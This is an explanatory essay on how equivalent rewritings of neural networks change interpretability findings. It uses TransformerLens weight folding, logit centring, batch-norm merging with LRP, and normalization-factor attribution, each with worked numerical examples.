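# When mathematically equivalent decompositions of a model yield different mechanistic stories

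## What it means for two descriptions of a network to be equivalent

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behavior by working out what each part computes and how the parts together produce the behavior. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's reverse-engineering approach as three steps: break the network into simpler pieces, form a hypothesis about what each piece does, and test the hypothesis. The first step is hard because researchers aren't given a list of the network's natural pieces. There are usually several ways to write down the same computation, all with identical outputs, and a piece that seems to produce a behavior in one version may seem to do nothing in another.

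The problem appears even in a network with one artificial neuron. ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose one network multiplies its input x by 3, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by 2, while another applies ReLU to x directly and multiplies the result by 6. The first computes 2·ReLU(3x) and the second computes 6·ReLU(x), which are equal for every x. For example, both networks output 6 when x is 1 and 0 when x is −1. But the first network amplifies the signal at both its input and output weights, while the second amplifies it only at the output weight.

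Because ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x) for any positive c, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU common in language models, does not have this property, as *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) points out, so the same rescaling changes the function. Whether two descriptions are equivalent therefore depends on details of the architecture, such as the activation function.

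### The parts of a transformer

Most of the cases concern transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and that vector is the starting value of the residual stream. The residual stream is a running vector at each token position: every layer adds its output to it, and every later layer takes its input from it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress how simple the bookkeeping is. The final vector at a position is a plain sum:

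final vector = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

Attention heads move information between positions. A head has four matrices. The query matrix W_Q turns the vector x_i at the current position into a query, and the key matrix W_K turns the vector x_j at each position up to and including the current one into a key. The dot product of query and key gives a score for each such position. Softmax, a function that exponentiates a list of scores and divides by their total, converts the scores into positive weights A_ij that add up to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern. The value matrix W_V then turns each x_j into a value, the head averages the values using the weights, and the output matrix W_O maps the average back into the residual stream:

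head output at position i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

The query and key matrices affect the result only through their product, and so do the value and output matrices. Each pair can therefore be written in many ways without changing the result, as a later section covers.

MLP layers work on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries, applies an activation function such as ReLU, and adds its output vector, scaled by the result, to the residual stream. Many recent models use a gated variant that multiplies two such signals together. The toy network above is an MLP with one neuron and a residual stream one number wide.

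Each layer's input first goes through a normalization step, LayerNorm or RMSNorm, which divides the vector by a measure of its size and applies learned scales. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean before dividing. After the last layer and a final normalization, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into logits, one score for each token the model could produce next. Each logit is the dot product of the normalized vector with the corresponding token's unembedding vector. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

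Even this description is one choice among several. The original account of transformers stacks the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into blocks, one per head, and show that running the heads separately and adding up their outputs gives the same result. Programmers favor the stacked version because it runs faster, while interpretability researchers favor the sum because it gives each head its own output, which lets them attribute effects to individual heads. Elhage and colleagues expect that, in general, when a computation has many equivalent forms, the most readable one will probably differ from the most efficient one.

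### What a mechanistic claim looks like

A well-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". On 100,000 sentences of this type, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The paper explains this behavior using 26 heads in seven classes. Some detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from John, and heads called Name Movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

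The same mechanistic claim, such as "This head causes the model to name Mary," can rest on quite different measurements.

Direct logit attribution assigns to each component (a head, an MLP layer or a neuron) the part of a logit that its output vector adds. For a Name Mover, the researcher takes the dot product of the head's output with the unembedding vector for "Mary". The last normalization divides the whole sum by a factor that depends on every component, so researchers usually hold that factor fixed. Wang and colleagues left the normalization out and acknowledged in a footnote that this meant their products were not properly scaled, though more careful approximations gave similar plots.

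Ablation replaces a component's output with a stand-in value, such as zero, an average, or the component's output on another sentence, to see what changes. Wang and colleagues called zero "an arbitrary value" and instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names. To their surprise, when they ablated the Name Movers, other heads that had not been doing that job took it over. A head can thus add a lot to the logit in the intact model and still look fairly dispensable under ablation.

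A circuit is a subset of components and connections that a researcher believes is responsible for a behavior. The standard test of a circuit's faithfulness is to ablate everything outside the subset and measure how much of the behavior remains. The 26 heads did well on this test but failed the hardest of the team's other tests.

Two descriptions of the same network could name different parts even if both were complete. Having several equivalent descriptions is therefore a separate problem from having an incomplete one, which critics often worry about with explanations of this sort. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a researcher who finds one mechanism may not be able to tell whether it is sufficient or whether several others also contribute.

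### Three grades of equivalence

"Equivalent" covers at least three relations here, and a finding about one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

An exact rewriting replaces a network's weights θ with new weights θ′ such that f(θ′, x) = f(θ, x) for every input x, where f is the network's output. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey these transformations, which other papers call reparameterizations or gauge transformations, in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Examples include turning 2·ReLU(3x) into 6·ReLU(x) and swapping two neurons in a layer together with all their weights. On a real computer, the outputs match only up to rounding error. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) reports discrepancies of about 10⁻¹⁷ in a small test network after random rescalings. If an internal measurement gives different results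 on the two versions, then the function the network computes does not by itself determine that measurement.

A re-division keeps the weights the same and splits a fixed total differently. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers. The output is 0 at the reference point (0, 0) and 1 at the input (1, 3), and the task is to divide that increase of 1 between x₁ and x₂.

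Integrated gradients, the paper's own method, moves both numbers along a straight line from the reference point to the input and adds up each one's effect. On that line x₁ is always the smaller number, so it gets all the credit. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from economics, changes the numbers one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results. If x₁ goes up first, the minimum stays at 0 until x₂ follows, so x₂ gets the credit. If x₂ goes up first, x₁ gets it, so each gets one half on average. Both splits add up to exactly 1, and the paper calls it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one. The same disagreement can arise when the credit is divided among heads and MLP layers instead of inputs. The two sides then agree about the network, its weights and its output, but use different rules for assigning credit.

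An approximate substitute matches the original within some error on the data tested. Unlike an exact rewriting, it is a different function, so further testing can show it to be wrong. Suppose someone tests 6·ReLU(x) only on inputs between −0.01 and 5, and proposes the line 6x as an explanation. The line is never off by more than 0.06 on those inputs, but at x = −1 it gives −6 where the original gives 0. It also has no threshold, which is arguably the most interesting thing about the original.

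Definitions of a faithful interpretation differ in what they require to match. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call an interpretation η-faithful when its output stays within an error η of the circuit's output on the chosen task. This condition alone doesn't limit the size of errors at intermediate steps. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) proposes axioms that also compare each component of the explanation with the corresponding component of the model. The axioms still require a separate check on the whole, because small errors in the parts can compound.

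### Implementation invariance and where it stops

One way to settle this is to require that explanations depend only on the function a network computes. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed such a rule for attribution methods. They call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, however different their insides. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires a method to give identical attributions for functionally equivalent networks.

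The argument for the axiom is strong when applied to attribution in their sense, which means assigning credit for an output to the *input* features, such as the pixels of an image. That task is defined without reference to the insides of the network. They also argue that if two settings of the weights give the same function, training may end at either one, depending on something as incidental as the random starting values, and an explanation should hardly depend on that. Ordinary gradients satisfy the axiom. In the toy example, the slope of the output with respect to x is 2 × 3 = 6 in one version and 6 × 1 = 6 in the other.

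The axiom is harder to apply inside the network. Functionally equivalent networks need not have the same parts, so it is unclear what identical attributions to parts would mean. Even when the parts do match up, familiar scores can change. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proved that exact rewritings of a standard transformer can put its attention heads in any order when the heads are ranked by the raw size of their weight gradients. Kim notes that input attributions are unaffected.

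Two of the three researchers who proposed the axiom also studied the internal parts of networks. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) define the conductance of a neuron as the amount of integrated-gradients credit that flows through it. They explicitly rely on "the network's own abstraction", meaning the hidden units as they stand. The properties they list for conductance are completeness (the scores in a layer add up to the change in output), linearity, and insensitivity to units that make no difference; they do not list implementation invariance.

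The toy network shows why one would hesitate to put it there. Here are several scores for its single neuron at x = 1, with x = 0 as the reference point:

| Score | 2·ReLU(3x) | 6·ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of the neuron | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient of the output with respect to the neuron | 2 | 6 |
| Activation times gradient | 6 | 6 |
| Conductance | 6 | 6 |
| Drop in output when the neuron is set to zero | 6 | 6 |

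The raw activation and the raw gradient change, but the other three scores do not, so they improve on the raw numbers. Conductance can still change, however, if the network has a second, identical neuron with an output weight of zero. Changing the two output weights from 6 and 0 to 100 and −94 leaves the function the same, because 100·ReLU(x) − 94·ReLU(x) = 6·ReLU(x), but conductance now assigns 100 to one neuron and −94 to the other.

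The new version is probably just an odd way of writing the old one for someone who will only ever run the network intact. But the two are not equivalent for someone who plans to remove a neuron, because without its second neuron the original still gives 6, while the rewritten network gives 100. An explanation that treated them as identical would hide this difference from the person who needs to know about it.

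### Bookkeeping or mechanism

Insertion sort and mergesort return the same sorted list when given the same numbers, but they work differently. Insertion sort takes items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Mergesort splits the list, sorts the pieces, and merges them. A researcher who applied implementation invariance to mechanisms without restriction would have to give the same explanation for both programs, and so couldn't mention inserting or merging. The researcher could say only that both programs sort, which was already known, and couldn't explain how they do it.

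Transformers can behave nearly the same while using different procedures. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four begin by sorting the numbers. The other two look for duplicates, since ten numbers from 1 to 10 with no repeats must include them all. The team built a transformer for each procedure and then produced 100 variants of each, with different sizes and weights. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy was little help in identifying which procedure a given model used, but differences were measurable in the models' internal vectors. On a score that is higher when two groups of models are harder to tell apart by their representations, different sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with one another, while sorting and duplicate-finding procedures averaged 0.01. The models' behavior matched only approximately, and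 the researchers knew the mechanisms only because they had built them in.

The opposite extreme, counting every change in the weights as a change of mechanism, is no more useful, because even two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons would need separate explanations. Theorists of computation have the same problem with programs. In *A metric on programs computing the same function*, Doubrovinski (2025) observes that computing the same function is too loose a test for being the same algorithm, while having identical source code is too strict, since even adding a comment changes the source code.

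Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no equivalence relation on programs correctly captures when two of them express the same algorithm. One of their examples is sorting a pile of exam papers by dividing it into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion, and merging the sorted stacks in pairs. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single stack holds the whole pile. Making the stacks slightly larger seems like an implementation detail, but enough of these changes turn mergesort into insertion sort. "The same algorithm" is therefore not a transitive relation, and an equivalence relation has to be transitive.

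Blass and colleagues also think that sameness depends on purpose. Suppose a program has to apply one function to the result of another. It can store the intermediate result, or it can save memory by recomputing parts of that result as needed. With plenty of memory and time the choice hardly matters, but under a tight limit on either, the two versions are different algorithms. Yanofsky (2006), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, had already called the judgment subjective. Doubrovinski replaces the yes-or-no relation with a distance between programs, but he also proves that for any function defined on infinitely many inputs, no procedure can estimate the distance even roughly, so computing it won't settle a dispute about attention heads.

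Some interpretability researchers would use a general rule to decide which descriptions count as equivalent. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) propose describing a network in a form that certain rewritings cannot alter, because they think such a form is likely to be easier to interpret. That seems a sensible default when a scaling factor moves between a neuron's input and output weights. It is less obviously right for the pair of neurons with weights 100 and −94, and it doesn't determine how to split the credit for min(x₁, x₂), where the weights never changed. Sun and Toneva accept that an interpretation is always relative to a chosen level of detail, but someone still has to choose that level.

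When two equivalent descriptions of a network suggest different mechanistic stories, their equivalence alone doesn't determine which differences between them reflect the mechanism and which are only different ways of writing the same computation. The researcher has to decide that in each case, based on what the explanation is for.

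## Folding normalization into neighbouring weights

Researchers often make their first choice between equivalent descriptions unknowingly, when they load a model. Many use TransformerLens, an open-source library for running language models and recording their activations. For years its loading function rewrote a model's weights by default. Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the new recommended loader, TransformerBridge, keeps the weights as published unless the researcher asks for the rewritten ones. The maintainers call this the biggest behavioral change in their migration guide.

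With the new loader, folding takes one extra line of code, a call to `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which by default applies the four rewritings below. A fifth, off by default, refactors the attention matrices, a kind of change covered in a later section. The old loader still works and applies all four automatically, though the maintainers intend to remove it in the next major version. So two people who load GPT-2 with the same library can get different weights, and an old notebook moved to the new loader may print different numbers until someone adds the extra line.

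| Rewriting | Change to the weights | Why the model's predictions stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Folding LayerNorm | W_eff = diag(γ)W and b_eff = b + βW | Two linear steps in a row amount to one |
| Centring the writing weights | Subtract from each output vector the mean of its own entries | LayerNorm subtracts that mean anyway |
| Centring the unembedding | Subtract the average unembedding vector from every token's vector | Softmax ignores a constant added to all logits |
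| Moving the value biases | New b_O = b_O + Σ_h b_V,h W_O,h, and every b_V = 0 | Attention weights add up to 1 |

These formulas follow the library's code in treating a vector as a row that multiplies a matrix from the left.

### The scale and the bias

Once LayerNorm has centred a vector and divided it by its size (the root mean square of its entries), it multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ and adds a learned bias β. The next layer then applies its own weights W and bias b. If n is the vector just before the scaling, the rest is

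(n·diag(γ) + β)W + b = n·diag(γ)W + (βW + b)

The right-hand side is a single linear layer with weights W_eff and bias b_eff. According to the comments in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, the source code of the old loader, folding does not change the computation. It leaves only a bare normalization. The division has to stay because the divisor depends on the input. The next section covers the problems this causes.

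Suppose the residual stream has two entries, γ is (10, 1), and a neuron has incoming weights (1, 1). In the published weights, the neuron appears to read both entries equally, and the cosine between its weight vector and the first axis is 0.71. Folding γ into the weights changes them to (10, 1). The cosine rises to 0.995, and the neuron now appears to read almost only the first entry.

Both descriptions are accurate. The weights (1, 1) apply to the vector after scaling, and the weights (10, 1) apply to the vector before scaling. The neuron receives the same number either way, so its activation doesn't change, and neither do the queries, keys, values, attention patterns or residual stream. Folding does change anything computed from the weight matrix alone, such as its norms and cosines, and the activations recorded between the normalization and the next layer.

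The folded weights are better for most questions about how components connect. Each normalization has its own γ, so the published weights of two layers are in different units, even though all layers share the residual stream. If an attention head writes along the first axis, we have to include the factor of 10 to calculate how strongly a later neuron picks that up. The published split between γ and W is also arbitrary, since γ = (5, 1) with weights (2, 1) would give the same neuron. Folding removes this freedom by setting γ to 1 everywhere. It also lets us rotate the residual stream without changing the output, at least in models with RMSNorm, as a later section discusses.

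With LayerNorm, n always has mean zero, so adding a constant to all of a neuron's incoming weights has no effect, and the library removes that constant after folding. The weights (10, 1) become (4.5, −4.5), and the cosine returns to 0.71. That return is an artifact of having only two entries, since LayerNorm then leaves only vectors of the form (a, −a) and there is no separate first entry to read. In a real model, the step removes one direction out of hundreds. With RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, the step would be an error. The maintainers specify in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* that users should switch it off when folding RMSNorm, so the cosine stays at 0.995 in that case.

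Folding matters a good deal for direct logit attribution, because the last normalization's γ sits between the residual stream and the unembedding. Suppose again that RMSNorm has γ = (10, 1), and that a token's published unembedding vector is (1, 1). One component writes (1, 0) to the stream and another writes (0, 2). Their dot products with the published vector are 1 and 2, so the second component appears to contribute more to the logit. With the folded vector, (10, 1), the dot products are 10 and 2, and the order reverses.

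TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* says that raw weights produce "different (wrong) attributions" in this kind of analysis. For γ, "wrong" is fair, but the error comes from leaving out the multiplication by γ rather than from the raw weights, and the two researchers disagreed only because one of them left it out. Multiplying by γ by hand gives 10 and 2 from the published weights as well (before dividing by the common normalization factor).

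Folding only works when a normalization comes directly before the layer that absorbs the scale. OLMo 2, an open language model, instead normalizes the output of each attention and MLP layer, so the old loader switches folding off for it. The loader also skips folding for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many parallel MLPs. In these models, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, and the error then grows. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a spread of about 0.002 in the logit errors of one such model, Mixtral, in half precision. It recommends higher precision or no weight processing.

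### The mean of the residual stream

In a model with LayerNorm before every layer, each LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the residual stream's entries, so the part of a component's output that is equal in every entry has no effect on anything downstream. The second rewriting removes that part from the weights. The library takes each vector in the token and position embeddings, the attention output matrices, the MLP output matrices and their biases, and subtracts the mean of the vector's entries.

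Centring leaves everything after a LayerNorm unchanged, but it can drastically change the stream itself. Suppose one component writes (4, 1, 1) and another writes (1, 4, 1). Their cosine is 0.5, so they seem to push in partly the same direction. After centring they are (2, −1, −1) and (−1, 2, −1), and their cosine is −0.5. A third component that writes (3, 3, 3) has the largest norm of the three before centring, but centring reduces its output to zero.

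Here there is a reason beyond convenience to prefer the centred weights. A researcher who ranks components by the size of what they write presumably wants to know how much that output could affect later layers, and (3, 3, 3) cannot affect them at all. The maintainers recommend centring because it gives the residual stream a meaningful zero, which is much the same reason.

The argument fails with RMSNorm, which turns (4, 1, 1) into about (1.63, 0.41, 0.41) but the centred (2, −1, −1) into about (1.41, −0.71, −0.71). The next layer therefore receives a different input, and the rewritten model is not equivalent to the original. In the version 2 code listed in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%*, the loader skips centring with a warning if a model doesn't use LayerNorm, or if it uses RMSNorm only at the end, but someone who centres by hand gets no warning.

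### A constant added to every logit

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The third rewriting can therefore make the logits average zero by subtracting the average unembedding vector from each token's unembedding vector, and the average unembedding bias from each token's bias.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C. One component adds (5, 5, 5) to their logits and another adds (2, 0, −2). By direct logit attribution, the first component contributes 5 to token A and the second contributes 2, so the first looks more responsible for the model predicting A. Centring the unembedding changes the contributions to (0, 0, 0) and (2, 0, −2), so only the second component now contributes to A. The model gives A a probability of about 87% in both versions.

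Centring does not change the logit difference between A and B, to which the first component adds 0 and the second adds 2 in both cases. A claim about why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John" can rest on such a difference and so stay the same under centring, but a claim about why the logit for "Mary" is high cannot.

Centring correctly gives zero credit to the first component, which raises every logit equally and so doesn't change the probabilities. Any other reference would also give it zero. The second component's credit of 2 for A, however, depends on using the average as the reference. This is a convention that gives a rare misspelling the same weight as the word "the". Subtracting token C's unembedding vector from all three would also leave the probabilities unchanged, but the second component would then contribute (4, 2, 0), with a credit of 4 for A. The component contributes 2 more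 to A than to B whichever reference is used, so that difference is a fact about the model.

This step preserves the model's probabilities but not its logits, so whether it counts as an exact rewriting depends on which of the two is treated as the output. The maintainers warn that logits in compatibility mode will not match those of the original model and attribute this to folding, but of the four steps, only this one changes the logits by more than rounding error.

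In some models, subtracting the same constant from every logit changes the output probabilities. Gemma 2 caps its logits by replacing each logit l with c·tanh(l/c), which flattens out for large l. With c = 30 and only two tokens, whose logits are 32 and 30, the cap reduces the logits to about 23.6 and 22.8. The gap shrinks to 0.8, and the first token gets a probability of 69%. If the logits are first centred to 1 and −1, the cap barely changes them, so the gap stays at about 2.0 and the probability becomes 88%. TransformerLens therefore turns off unembedding centring for models with such a cap.

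GPT-2 needs one more adjustment because it uses the same table to embed and unembed tokens. The new loader copies the table first, so that centring affects only the unembedding. The rewritten GPT-2 therefore has two different tables, and each token's input and output vectors are identical only in the published version.

### A constant inside each head

In many models, the values that an attention head averages all include the same constant vector, the value bias b_V. Averaging copies of one vector gives that vector back, provided the weights add up to 1:

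Σ_j A_ij (x_j W_V + b_V) W_O = Σ_j A_ij x_j W_V W_O + b_V W_O

The last term does not depend on the attention pattern or the text. The fourth rewriting removes it from every head in the layer and adds it to the layer's output bias b_O, which does not belong to any one head. If a head's attention weights could sum to less than 1, the term would vary with the input and the rewriting could not move it into b_O.

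Even models without a value bias can need this step, because folding LayerNorm creates one. The LayerNorm bias β, multiplied by W_V, becomes the constant βW_V. GPT-Neo, for example, has no query, key or value biases, so the library adds biases of zero to hold the folded constants, then moves the value bias into the output bias.

Suppose a head attends to "Mary" and direct logit attribution credits it with 3 units towards "Mary", 2.5 of which come from the value bias. The head would contribute those 2.5 units even if it attended to "store" or a comma. Folding the value bias into the layer's output bias reduces the head's credit to 0.5 and increases the output bias's credit by 2.5. The layer's total and the attention pattern stay the same, so in both versions a reader may be tempted to conclude that the head copies "Mary" to the output.

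Ablation results can also change, which is perhaps more surprising because ablation is supposed to test what the model really does. Setting the head's output to zero lowers the score for "Mary" by 3 units in the published model and by 0.5 in the rewritten one, where the constant arrives by another route. These figures ignore any reaction from later layers. Wang and colleagues already considered zero an arbitrary replacement, and here it makes the two models' results differ by 2.5 units. Replacing the output with its average over other sentences avoids the problem. If the varying part of the head's contribution averages 0.2, the loss is 3 − 2.7 = 0.3 in the published model and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in the rewritten one.

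In the comments on this step, the TransformerLens developers say that a head's value bias has nothing to do with the head. That's right for someone studying what the head does with the text, but less so for someone predicting the effect of deleting the head from the published weights, because doing so also removes the bias.

### The same problem in image classifiers

Researchers who explain image classifiers ran into all this earlier, with batch normalization. During training, a batch normalization layer adjusts each signal using its mean and variance over the current batch of images. At test time it uses fixed running values μ and σ² instead, so it only subtracts one constant, multiplies by another and adds a third. Unlike LayerNorm, whose divisor changes with the input, it can disappear entirely into a neighbouring layer. If a linear layer with weights w and bias b comes first, and the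 batch normalization has scale s and shift t, the merged layer has

w_new = s·w / √(σ² + ε) and b_new = s·(b − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + t

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

The merged network gives the same answer as the original for every image, but layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a popular way of drawing heatmaps, can give a different map. LRP starts with the score for a class and passes it back layer by layer to the pixels as "relevance". The total stays fixed at each layer, and each unit's relevance is divided among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. In one common version of the rule, the share of input i is x_i w_i⁺ / Σ_k x_k w_k⁺, where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise.

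Merging a normalization layer into the next linear layer can change how LRP divides relevance between the inputs. Suppose the inputs are x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. The normalization layer subtracts 2 from x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged, and the linear layer adds the results, so the output is 1 + 1 = 2. LRP divides this 2 in proportion to the values entering the linear layer, which are both 1, so each gets 1. If relevance then passes unchanged through the normalization layer, as in some earlier work, each input also gets 1. The merged layer computes x₁ + x₂ − 2. Its output is still 2, but the values entering it are 3 and 1, so LRP assigns 1.5 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂.

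The rule uses only the values that enter a layer, so its result depends on where one layer ends and the next begins. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu et al., 2022) describes this as a violation of implementation invariance, an axiom that plain gradients satisfy.

Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, compared heatmaps from merged networks with heatmaps that bypassed the normalization layers. They used handwritten digits and small color photographs, and judged the maps by eye, expecting a good map to highlight the pixels a person would pick. Merging improved the maps for convolutional networks. For fully connected networks with batch normalization, which classified about 97% or more of the digits correctly, the maps highlighted the middle of the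 image with or without merging, and the team called them unusable. However, judging by eye can't distinguish a bad explanation from a good explanation of a network that uses the wrong pixels.

Pahde and colleagues replaced the eye with measurements. They call the merging "canonization", because it puts the network into a standard form, and tested it on four image classifiers with pictures from 50 ImageNet classes. To measure faithfulness, they blurred regions of each picture in order of relevance and recorded how far the class score fell on average, so a higher number is better. These are their results without and with canonization, for a related method called Excitation Backprop and two standard sets of LRP rules:

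| Network | Excitation Backprop | LRP-α2β1 | LRP-ε+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.26 → 0.33 |

The gains are large for DenseNet, small for VGG and absent for ResNet, and one of the EfficientNet scores falls by almost a third. Canonization often gives better scores for localization, the share of relevance that lands inside a box drawn around the object. For VGG-16 with LRP-α2β1, that share rose from 0.65 to 0.77, and for DenseNet with Excitation Backprop, from 0.53 to 0.73. But for EfficientNet it fell with two of the three methods. Pahde and colleagues attribute the bad LRP-α2β1 result to the rules, which they consider a poor choice for EfficientNet. They may be right, but the same explanation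 could equally apply when a network scores badly without canonization.

They also tried 2,592 combinations of rule settings on another network, half of them with canonization, and found that canonization strongly affected which early-layer settings gave the most faithful maps. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, likewise found that LRP could localize better than every other method they tested, but only with carefully chosen rules, and that it was sensitive to how the model was formulated.

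### Truer, or only standard?

The merged network is arguably the truer description, although its heatmap still depends on the boundaries between its own layers. At test time the normalization layer is only fixed arithmetic left over from training, and no experiment on inputs and outputs could reveal where it ends and the next layer begins. An explanation that depends on that boundary therefore depends on something irrelevant to the classification.

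The form isn't unique, either. In DenseNet a ReLU sits between the normalization and the next linear layer, so Pahde and colleagues had to swap the normalization and the ReLU and invent an activation function with a movable threshold to make the merge possible. They also mention that one could canonize only parts of a network. When a convolutional layer pads the image with zeros after normalizing it, the merged bias would have to differ near the edges, which a standard convolutional layer cannot do. Pahde and colleagues describe the result as the canonical form of all models that compute the same function, which is too strong. For example, 2·ReLU(3x) and 6·ReLU(x) compute the same function, but merging would leave them as different networks because neither contains a normalization layer.

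In the small example, the two heatmaps measure x₁ from different points. If the 2 that the normalization layer subtracts is the running average of x₁, the unmerged version credits x₁ with 1, the amount by which it exceeds its average. The merged version credits it with 3, its distance from zero. Faithfulness scores can show that one of these conventions works better with a given rule on a given network, but not that zero is the correct point to measure from. Integrated gradients gives the merged and unmerged networks identical credits, 3 and 1 if the reference input is (0, 0), and 1 and 1 if it is (2, 0). The researcher still has to choose between those two references, but no longer does so by accident when merging a layer.

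## Dividing a logit among components that share a normalization factor

Folding takes the learned scale and bias out of a normalization layer, but it leaves the division. RMSNorm divides the final vector r, which has d entries, by its root mean square:

S = √((r₁² + … + r_d²) / d)

With LayerNorm, r is the vector after centring. Since every component adds to r, S depends on all of them. When one head writes a larger vector, S usually grows, and every other component then adds less to every logit.

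Suppose the residual stream has two entries, the normalization is RMSNorm, and only two components, a = (3, 0) and b = (0, 4), write to the stream. The token's unembedding vector is (1, 0), so its logit is the first entry of the normalized vector. The sum of the components is (3, 4), the normalization factor S is √12.5 ≈ 3.536, and the logit is 3 / 3.536 ≈ 0.849.

Direct logit attribution holds S fixed at 3.536. It credits a with 0.849 and b with 0. The credits always add up exactly to the logit because dividing by a fixed number is a linear operation.

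A component's direct effect comes from taking its output c out of the final vector, recomputing S, and comparing the logits:

direct effect of c = logit(r) − logit(r − c)

Without b, the vector is (3, 0), S falls to 2.121, and the logit rises to 1.414. The direct effect of b is therefore 0.849 − 1.414 = −0.566. So b is irrelevant by direct logit attribution and suppressive by direct effect, although the weights, the input and the logit are the same in both cases. (Direct effect is narrower than a full ablation, which also lets later layers react to the loss.)

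Calling b "suppressive" isn't quite right either, because b can also raise a logit. Suppose a second token has the unembedding vector (−1, 0). Its logit is −1.414 without b and −0.849 with it, so b pulls both tokens' logits towards zero. If these two tokens are the whole vocabulary, b lowers the first token's probability from 94% to 85%, and it would do the same to the second token if a pointed the other way. Using logit differences removed the effect of constants added to every logit, but it doesn't help here. Direct logit attribution assigns b none of the 1.697 gap between the two tokens' logits, yet removing b widens the gap to 2.828.

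### Other ways to divide 0.849

Direct effects don't always add up to the logit. Removing a lowers the logit from 0.849 to 0, so its direct effect is 0.849, but the two direct effects sum to 0.283. A researcher can let S change and still get contributions that sum exactly to the logit by starting from an empty vector, which has a logit of 0, and adding the components one at a time. Each component's contribution then depends on the order in which they are added.

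| Way of dividing | Credit to a | Credit to b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze S at 3.536 | 0.849 | 0 | 0.849 |
| Remove each component alone and recompute S | 0.849 | −0.566 | 0.283 |
| Add a, then b | 1.414 | −0.566 | 0.849 |
| Add b, then a | 0.849 | 0 | 0.849 |
| Average the two orders | 1.131 | −0.283 | 0.849 |

*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) applies this kind of ordered split to whole layers, and to a token's probability instead of its logit. The method starts from a baseline vector, moves through the model's hidden states in order, and credits each layer with the change in probability since the previous one. It freezes neither the normalization nor the softmax, and the credits sum exactly to the total change.

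The network's own layer order is a natural one to use, but the result still depends on which layers the researcher includes. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, answered a question about Vietnam's capital, layer 12 got 0.96 of the credit for the word "capital". It was the earliest layer in the chosen set, so it also got credit for the contributions of the layers below it. Nguyen also acknowledges that the method ignores any effect a layer has through the layers above it.

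Freezing S remains common. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model not to say a word can backfire, fixes S at its actual value and reports that the MLP contribution to the target word's logit is positive at every late layer, while the attention contribution becomes negative in the last few. These signs reflect the direction in which each layer writes and omit any effect the layer has on the logit by making the vector longer or shorter.

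*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks the final rescaling as the mildest of three errors in scores based on the direct path, less serious than the effects of later attention heads and later MLP layers. It argues that the rescaling factor S is about the same for every head at a given step, so it changes the size of the scores but not their order. This holds when the factor is frozen, but not for direct effects, because S then depends on which head is removed.

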